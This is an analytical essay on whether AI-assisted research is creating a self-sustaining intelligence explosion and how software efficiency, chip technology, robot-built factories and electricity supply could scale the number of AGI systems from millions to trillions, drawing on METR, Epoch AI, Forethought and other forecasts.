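Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or compute. As their measure of ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers:

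- The returns to research effort, *r*. They take this to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- How much a more efficient method raises a model's score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- How much research effort rises when the score goes up by one point. Nobody has measured this directly.

The loop can sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15 percent per point.

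Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been around 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff time is only one input to research. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been growing, so the recent effect may be larger than the average.

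The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If the higher estimate were right and research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Tadepalli's result has the same weakness. He finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

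Newer survey answers are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5, and if research effort actually doubled, the gain would meet the 15 percent threshold.

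These answers may be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an influential 2025 study in which AI made software engineers less productive.

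### Whether progress has sped up

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, and a new type of model can speed up progress without any feedback loop.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November, is the most detailed so far. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to NDTV's *Anthropic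 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR describes this as making as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but considers that figure very uncertain. Reasoning models seem an unlikely explanation this time, because they had already arrived during METR's earlier comparison period. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, which fits the arithmetic above, since AI could not have doubled the pace just by leading a quarter of the work.

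Diario Popular reports that the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster.

Readers also have to take much of the analysis on trust. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He agrees that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. METR accepts no payment for such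 work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck large enough to prevent further acceleration. This would be the most direct evidence yet about the obstacles above, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't tell, for example, how closely METR examined the supply of chips for experiments.

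Sceptics have argued that, apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, public models have kept improving at the same rate as before. thezvi was doubtful but considers this a valid argument up to the point when METR included Anthropic's internal models, which no longer fit the old trend. The strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from a few models that outsiders can't test. It surprised some experts who already took the feedback loop seriously, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

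Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company told investors it might soon meet this threshold, and within weeks, on 10 November, said that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR thinks Anthropic may have recognised the change late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk.

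A doubled pace may not be the start of an explosion. If Anthropic has shifted compute to AI researchers as quickly as OpenAI has, part of the gain may be a one-time effect. OpenAI could not increase a share of its compute 100-fold many times before it had no more to shift. Progress might then continue at twice its old pace without speeding up further.

Even that would greatly increase the number of AGI systems if it applied to the compute needed to run them. Efficiency that had been improving 3.3-fold a year would improve about 11-fold, so a fixed stock of chips running ten million systems could run a billion in just under two years instead of nearly four. But METR's index measures how well models perform, not how much compute each copy uses, so the compute needed per copy may not have fallen any faster than before.

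## Whether an intelligence explosion would mean more systems or more capable ones

An intelligence explosion could multiply the number of AGI systems a thousandfold, leave it unchanged, or reduce it. When software becomes more efficient, its owner can run more copies on the same chips, run the existing copies faster, or replace them with a more capable model that uses more compute. The feedback loop does not mathematically require the owner to choose more copies.

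### Copies, speed or ability

Suppose the world's chips can run ten million AGI systems, and software then becomes a thousand times as efficient. With no new chips, the number of systems would be:

10 million × 1,000 ÷ (*v* × *q*)

Here *v* is how many times faster each copy runs than before, and *q* is how many times as much compute the new model needs as the old one when both run at the same speed with equally efficient software.

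| How the owner uses the gain | *v* | *q* | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of the same model | 1 | 1 | 10 billion |
| The same copies, running faster | 1,000 | 1 | 10 million |
| Some of each | 10 | 10 | 100 million |
| A more capable model | 1 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| An even larger model | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes collective, speed and quality superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Ten billion copies of an AGI system that each answered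 customers' questions alone would probably not be a collective superintelligence, because nothing would combine their work.

More copies don't help when each step of a task needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples of such problems, including the simulation of some physical systems. If a calculation has a thousand dependent steps of an hour each, a million copies still need a thousand hours, while one copy running ten times as fast needs a hundred.

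Counting copies can miss most of the growth in labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much labour but only 30 times as many workers.

If a problem is beyond a system's abilities, running more copies of the system or running it faster would not solve it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether current models can go beyond existing concepts, or whether AI would surpass people only through speed and memory. If extra compute could not produce better ideas, owners would have little reason to choose larger models. So far they have had good reason to choose them, even though Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models has become more expensive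 each year.

### Why ability is harder to model

The standard growth equations track only efficiency, so they leave out this choice. Ord therefore treats the labour explosion they describe as roughly a lower bound on what could happen, since a company would presumably work on making AI more intelligent instead whenever that helped more.

Replacing efficiency with intelligence in the equations would be difficult, because researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Ord contrasts the usual approach, which tests how many kinds of task a system can do, with the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. People who agreed on one of these views would still have to decide how much weight to give each skill.

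Judging whether AI ability is accelerating also requires a scale for measuring it, and the answer can depend on which scale a researcher uses. Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess, which is a logarithm of a player's strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a chess program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo points but exponentially in its odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one. The number of copies doesn't have this problem, since ten million is twice as many as five million however one measures ability.

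A measure can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but its reliability only rises to 100 percent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system might still be bad at learning from experience or thinking of new ideas.

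### An explosion that needs both

Tadepalli's model reintroduces ability by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the work it does per unit of compute.

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of 900 more. As AI learns more tasks, the people can concentrate on the rest, and total research rises. Once AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the work of the people and the AI can be spread evenly across all of them, and the company has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. If AI then learns the last 10 percent, total research doesn't rise any further, because the same 900 AI workers would be spread over more tasks.

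Efficiency gains alone stall as well, because some tasks still need people. An explosion therefore requires two ratios to be above 1:

- For efficiency, the ratio is *g*ₑ ÷ *g*ᵣ.
- For capability, the ratio is *g*ₕ ÷ ((1 − σ) × *g*ᵣ).

*g*ₑ is the growth rate of efficiency, *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of research effort, and *g*ₕ is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

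Efficiency has grown at a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year and research effort at 0.86, so the first ratio is 1.07. For the second, he estimates that each time METR's time horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people. Counting only the horizon growth that comes from better software, he gets 3.45.

In Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency ratio is above 1 in 56 percent of cases and the capability ratio in 85 percent, but both are above 1 in only 49 percent. He warns against reading the last figure as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges of his inputs to cover the published estimates. The efficiency ratio also compares periods that don't match. The figure for research effort mostly covers the years since late 2022, while his main source for efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. The estimated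 ratio is 1.07, close enough to 1 that this mismatch alone could change whether it is above the threshold. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together.

Tadepalli likens efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, and without them his model never produces an explosion. These gains don't have to come from running more systems, because he also counts better work on a task as efficiency. If a new AI model writes code that is twice as valuable for the same compute, it counts as two programmers. The workforce in his model could therefore grow a thousandfold while the number of running copies stayed the same.

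His model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue. Suppose a company can run a thousand experiments a month and one in a hundred leads to an improvement. If a system chose experiments well enough to raise this to one in twenty, progress would be five times as fast with the same number of copies and experiments. If those improvements gave its successor still better taste, progress could keep accelerating even with a small population of systems.

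### When more compute improves both

When the supply of chips is growing, a company faces less of a trade-off between running more copies of a model and training a more capable one, because it can use new chips for both. Epoch AI argues that this makes output grow faster than compute.

Its argument has two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much. The second is that a developer can reach the same performance with less training if each task gets more compute when the model runs, for example by generating several answers and choosing the best. Together they imply that:

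*output* ∝ *I* × *T*^*k*

*I* is the compute used to run the model, *T* is the compute used to train it, and *k* measures how much running compute a better-trained model saves. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *k* is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. In its example, a company starts with 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same amount for running the model.

| Training (10²⁶ FLOP) | Running (10²⁶ FLOP) | Total | Output |
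|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Doubling total compute quadruples output but increases the number of copies by a smaller factor. If the developer scales model size and training data equally, twice the training compute gives a model about 1.4 times as large. Twice the running compute then supports about 1.4 times as many copies at the same speed, and each produces about 2.8 times as much. After ten such doublings, output would be about a million times as high, with 32 times as many copies. If the developer instead kept the model the same size and trained it on more data, the number of copies would double each time.

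Epoch AI accepts that the trade-off eventually stops working. It typically holds over a few factors of ten, and beyond some amount of training a model gets no better at a given task. A company that only wanted to translate routine letters might soon reach that point, and would then use extra chips to run more copies. In scientific research, larger models might keep doing better for much longer. If *k* were 0.5 instead of 1, doubling total compute would multiply output by about 2.8.

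### How many copies can usefully work on research

Epoch AI assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much. This is reasonable for translation, since a second copy can translate a different letter, but much less so for research, where two copies may make the same discovery. The second discovery takes as much work as the first but adds almost nothing. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on computer chip research, warns that separate groups may use AI agents to improve the same kind of program and find the same improvements.

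The standard growth model accounts for duplicated research effort through λ, but it still implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

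Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would raise the limit, because engineers could test many changes at the same time.

The effect on an explosion depends on how quickly these tools improve:

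- If they improve at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, the standard result still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the rest of technology, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

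Nobody knows which is most likely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents start mostly duplicating work.

Copies of one model might reach the limit early because they share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If *n* copies estimate how well an idea will work, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, a standard statistical formula shows that their average is only as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are about as accurate as nine independent judges, and a million copies are about as accurate as ten.

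Some indirect evidence suggests that science is already narrowing. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent. This is weak evidence about AI systems acting as researchers, because people chose the topics, and the scientists who adopted AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. A 5 percent narrowing is also a small loss if the extra papers are useful.

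Developers can probably reduce the problem by training copies differently, and Trammell expects that this will eventually let them make AI teams more varied than human ones. Identical copies also have an advantage, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of education. He thinks this could produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together.

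These limits apply to research much more than to the total number of AGI systems. If a company could run ten million copies but only one million could usefully do research, it could rent the other nine million to hospitals and banks. It could also replace its million researchers with a more capable model, and would have more reason to do so as extra copies became less useful. A low limit would therefore slow the feedback loop but still leave plenty of work for a large population of systems.

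### One dominant system or a society of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next explosion to come from many interacting agents. They think the traditional picture, in which one mind improves itself until it surpasses everyone, is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from better social organisation. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

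Their most direct evidence comes from inside individual models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view while working on a problem, even though developers had rewarded such models only for correct answers. When the researchers deliberately strengthened this conversational pattern, they found evidence that it contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems.

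This is good evidence that disagreement improves reasoning, but weak evidence that an explosion requires a large population. The debate took place within a single instance, so one dominant system could presumably debate with itself. The historical argument is also incomplete. Chimpanzees live in groups but never developed writing, which suggests that organisation helps only when the individuals are capable enough. Tadepalli's doubt that any number of first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher supports this.

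A large population could also act as one dominant system. Evans and colleagues note that a corporation with many members can act as a single agent. If one company ran a billion copies of one model and directed them towards the same goals, the copies could together outpace every rival, much as Yudkowsky expected a single AI to do. Evans and colleagues could therefore be right that intelligence will be spread over many agents, even if power is concentrated.

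They argue that societies of agents will need institutions like courts, which work through roles such as judge and attorney that different people can fill. Such institutions would be a form of Trammell's parallelization technology, and building them may be as important as building more agents.

Evans and colleagues give no calculation or date for their trillions of agents, and not all of those agents would be AGIs. They describe agents that copy themselves to work on parts of a problem and disappear when they finish. If an agent ran a thousand helpers for ten minutes each day, it would add only about seven to the average number running. So trillions of agents might exist over a year with far fewer running at any moment.

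### When the number and the explosion come apart

An intelligence explosion would leave few systems if larger models used up efficiency gains as quickly as researchers produced them. This is most likely if a small improvement in research taste helps more than thousands of extra copies, or if only a limited number of copies can usefully do research in parallel. A company might also keep its best system private and use nearly all its chips to run it. The number of systems could then stay at ten million, or fall, while AI became far more capable.

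Reaching a large population without an explosion requires fewer conditions. In the earlier fast case, the population reaches a billion systems in a little over two years with no software feedback loop. Numbers would grow especially fast if ability stopped improving soon after AGI, because owners would have no better model to use their gains on. Similar growth could happen at the end of an explosion. Ord lists several possible ceilings on ability, including the limits of training data and of today's kinds of algorithm. If ability reached a ceiling while efficiency was still improving, later gains would have to go into running more copies or running them faster.

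Even an explosion that mostly increased ability could produce a very large population, because owners don't have to use all their chips the same way. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, they could run a few extremely capable systems on nine tenths of their chips and a billion AGIs of the original ability on the remaining tenth. If efficiency could improve only a hundredfold before ordinary AGIs began to lose ability, that tenth would run a hundred million.

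## How AI-built chips, robots and power could carry the number to trillions

A trillion AGI systems would probably need far more chips and electricity than the world now has, even after large gains in software efficiency. AI could help industry supply them by designing better chips and controlling the robots that build factories and power plants. Supplying enough of both would probably take around a decade, or much less if each system could run on about one watt.

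### Why software may not be enough

Growing from ten million systems to a trillion on the same chips would require software to become 100,000 times as efficient, which would probably leave each model too small to be an AGI.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better software could make AI training about a trillion times more efficient. It supposes that the first AI to match top humans takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 100,000 times less, and Forethought guesses that software could become ten million times as efficient as the brain at learning. However, training efficiency doesn't determine how many copies the chips can run.

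Fortunately for anyone who wants a trillion systems, gains from different sources multiply. Each row of this table gives a 100,000-fold increase.

| Gain in running efficiency from software | Gain in computing power per chip | Growth in the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 times | none | none |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 100 times |
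| none | none | 100,000 times |

The middle rows seem much easier to achieve than the first or the last.

### Two slower loops

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). Existing factories can then produce more powerful chips. Those chips run more AI systems, or more capable ones, which do the research to improve the next generation of chips.

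The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots controlled by AI mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run new chip factories. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots to build more factories.

Both loops run more slowly than the software loop, where the main delay is training new models. According to Forethought, new chip technology takes months to install in a factory, and printing a large stock of the new chips takes many more months. A new factory takes years to build. The delays also vary within each loop. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but they have to wait for an improved ASML machine to be built and installed.

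Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can collect training data on software research from their own staff, whose work is entirely digital. Chip research is harder to automate because chip researchers work at other companies, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and need physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

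The last delay could be shorter than it looks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but these machines lacked a cheap, competent controller. If Binder is right, the third loop would mainly have to wait for manufacturers to make enough robots, which might not take long either. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which produce about 90 million cars a year, could instead produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots.

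### How strong the loops are and how far they could run

Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, AI improves only software. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to expand chip production too. The table gives Forethought's rough odds that progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

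| Type of explosion | Chance of accelerating | Room added by its newest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50 percent | a trillionfold |
| AI-technology | about 75 percent | a millionfold |
| Full-stack | about 90 percent | 100,000-fold |

The odds rise partly because hardware research has been so productive. 80,000 Hours reports that between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. Computing power doubled about twenty times while investment doubled about four times, so *r* for hardware was close to 5, compared with roughly 1 for software. Forethought expects lower returns in future, because AI would add thinking but not laboratories, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. For chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design then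 makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

These odds leave out regulation and war, and they don't measure how fast the number of systems would grow. A loop with high returns and a delay of several years could add fewer systems in its first decade than a loop with lower returns that takes three months.

The delays might eventually shrink a great deal. Forethought considers it conceivable that AI progress could become 100 times as fast as today, and points out that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows whether a chip factory could copy itself anywhere near that fast.

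Hardware limits seem to leave ample room for a trillion systems. Chip technology could improve about 100-fold with today's kinds of chips, and about a millionfold if it approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The number of chips could grow about 100,000-fold using energy collected on Earth, and another billionfold using all the energy the Sun emits. A 100-fold improvement in chips and a thousandfold increase in their number would be enough to go from ten million systems to a trillion, without any improvement in software.

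Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible. If every gain went into running more copies, they would affect a population of ten million very differently:

- In the gradual scenario, progress accelerates only once AI is also building chip factories. The population grows at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 to begin with, and much later starts to double within months.
- In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down. The population jumps to ten billion and then has to wait for new hardware.
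- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, which would allow ten trillion systems before anyone finished a new factory.

The rapid scenario's numbers are hard to believe, because each AGI would have to run on a millionth of the compute it needed at the start. Improvement on that scale would more likely produce far more capable systems. The bumpy scenario requires much less software improvement, and most of its growth from ten billion to a trillion AGIs would depend on chips and power.

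### How much automation an explosion needs

Growth could become explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, long before AI does all the work in any of these loops. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. For example, better software helps to design chips, and better chips let more AI researchers work on software. Higher output also pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they explain that this happens when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

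A simplified version of the condition, which leaves out all technology except software and chips, is:

*f*ₛ × *r*ₛ + *f*ₕ × *r*ₕ + *f*ₚ > 1

- *f*ₛ, *f*ₕ and *f*ₚ are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, in hardware research, and in producing goods and services.
- *r*ₛ and *r*ₕ are the returns to research effort in software and hardware.

The left side is the number of further doublings of AI labour that follow from one doubling. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, doubling AI labour raises research effort by a fifth of a doubling. With an *r*ₕ of 5, that is enough to double the computing power a dollar buys. The last term represents the extra chips that higher output pays for, assuming the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips and its other equipment grows in step.

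Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for *r*ₛ. With that value and an *r*ₕ of 5, AI would have to do about 14 percent of the tasks in all three areas. Davidson and colleagues' fuller model, which includes other technology, has a threshold of 13 percent. They find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate. They also find that automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward an explosion as automating a task in final production.

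The simplified condition also shows how the loops can reinforce each other. If AI did all software research but *r*ₛ was only 0.8, software progress would slow down without the other loops. Automating a little over 3 percent of the tasks in hardware research and production would bring the total above 1. If AI instead did 26 percent of software research, the share that Anthropic reports for its own work, and nothing else, the total would be about 0.3.

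In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model's output becomes infinite within six years. But they warn that this could take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough. The condition shows whether growth would eventually run away, but not how long that would take.

The low threshold also depends on the assumption that shortages of human work never hold everything else back. If they do, each additional AI worker adds less and less, as in the weakest-link argument. Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks matter, but they also show that AI could overcome them by learning new tasks quickly enough. The 13 percent figure is therefore better evidence that the loops strengthen one another than that an explosion is close.

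The economic loop may already be working to some extent. AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year, according to 80,000 Hours, while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. As long as revenue keeps pace, they can pay for more chips even without robots.

### How fast a robot economy could double

An industrial explosion is very rapid growth in physical production, driven by robots that can build more robots and everything those robots need. Today's economy can't grow this way because new factories need more workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder notes that Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would strengthen the incentive to invest. A $30,000 robot that did the job of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of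 continuous work.

Binder estimates the speed limit using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each one uses. He uses both to calculate how long a fully automated economy would take to produce a second copy of all its equipment, including the robots and chips that replace its workers. He estimates that, with no new technology, the economy would double in about a year if it reinvested everything.

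The published estimates vary with what they assume:

| Estimate | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, with general-purpose robots under $10,000 (30 percent growth a year) | 2.6 years |
| Binder, including construction delays | under 2 years |
| Binder, reinvesting half of output | 20 months |
| Binder, reinvesting everything | about 1 year |
| Binder, after production methods adapt to robots | 4 to 8 months |

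The last estimate comes from the third part of Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In this estimate, factories run around the clock, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and choose methods that need more labour, since labour is now cheap. The first part of the series lists four earlier estimates that broadly agree with a doubling time of about a year, but they all assume full automation, so their agreement doesn't make that assumption any more likely.

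An economy that doubled every year would grow much faster than any in history, but past accelerations were larger. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years since industrialization. Growth became about 250 times as fast with farming, then about 67 times as fast again with industry. Annual doubling would make it 15 times as fast as it is now. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they weaken the argument that growth must stay near its recent rate.

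The supply of AI computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months, so annual doubling would be a slowdown for chips. This supply can outgrow the rest of the economy because chips are still a small part of total output, but it can't do so for long once they become a large part. An industrial explosion would matter most after that, by letting electricity, buildings and machinery grow fast enough for the supply of chips to keep doubling.

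### Objections from building things

The economy could not start doubling every year as soon as AGI arrived, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal, as the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

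Permits could slow construction further. Binder replies that an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, so if a country or state refused the robots, its neighbours would get richer. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, his main result is roughly annual doubling even with heavy regulation. His argument about location is more convincing for solar farms than for advanced chips, whose supply chain runs through a few countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A long delay in one of them could hold up everyone. Forethought expects countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger part if an explosion depends on building factories.

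Materials seem a weaker obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so minerals could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objects that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The reader accepts that manufacturers would use less as prices rose, but electronics depend on gold, so a shortage would affect chips more than most products.

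A shortage of specialised machines is a more serious limit on the number of AGI systems. An input-output table treats each industry as making one average product, so it can show whether the economy has enough machinery in total, but not whether a single supplier can double its output of the machines that print advanced chips. Those machines need parts and skills that few companies have, and much of the knowledge is not written down. If the machines remained scarce, manufacturers could make more chips of older designs, but each copy of an AGI would then use more electricity.

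Some tasks may also still need people. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to those tasks and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. A 20-fold increase would take ten billion systems to 200 billion, so reaching a trillion would require AI to learn those tasks.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models manufacturing organised by people, which it fits to a scenario for 2025 to 2050, separately from production by the androids themselves, which is still hypothetical. In its model, the androids' output is proportional to *a* × exp(*K* × *a*), where *a* is their number. As the population grows, each android becomes more productive if *K* is positive and less productive if *K* is negative. There is no record of androids building androids from which to estimate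 *K*, so even its sign is uncertain.

### The electricity a trillion systems need

In the earlier example of ten million systems, each used a tenth of an H100. The world's AI chips draw roughly 700 watts per H100 equivalent, so each system would draw about 70 watts, or around 100 with cooling and other equipment. A human brain uses about 20 watts.

| Number of systems | At 100 watts each | At 20 watts each | At 1 watt each |
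|---|---|---|---|
| A billion | 100 GW | 20 GW | 1 GW |
| Ten billion | 1 TW | 200 GW | 10 GW |
| A trillion | 100 TW | 20 TW | 1 TW |

The world's data centres drew about 50 gigawatts (GW) on average in 2025. A billion systems at 100 watts each would need about twice as much. A trillion would need nearly thirty times the world's average electricity output of about 3.5 terawatts (TW), or 3,500 GW. Even if each system used as little power as a human brain, a trillion would use about as much as humanity now gets from all sources, including the fuel in cars and furnaces.

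About 170,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth, more than a thousand times the 100 TW needed. Solar panels that delivered an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night would have to cover 2.5 million square kilometres to supply that much, slightly more than the area of Algeria. 80,000 Hours cites a Forethought estimate that 5 percent of solar energy could run 100 trillion robots about as efficient as the human body. The difficulty is building the power plants quickly. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with current technology, energy limits growth more than any other sector because its equipment takes so long to produce enough to replace itself.

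The next table gives estimates of how long it would take until half of the world's electricity could power a trillion systems. The estimates use Binder's schedule for the United States for the whole world, so the first doubling takes four years and the second takes two. Later doublings take either one year, his estimate with current methods, or two years, which is closer to his estimate without fossil fuels.

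| Power per system | Electricity needed, compared with today | With later doublings of one year | With later doublings of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watts | 57 times | 9.8 years | 13.7 years |
| 20 watts | 11 times | 7.5 years | 9 years |
| 1 watt | 0.6 times | no growth needed | no growth needed |

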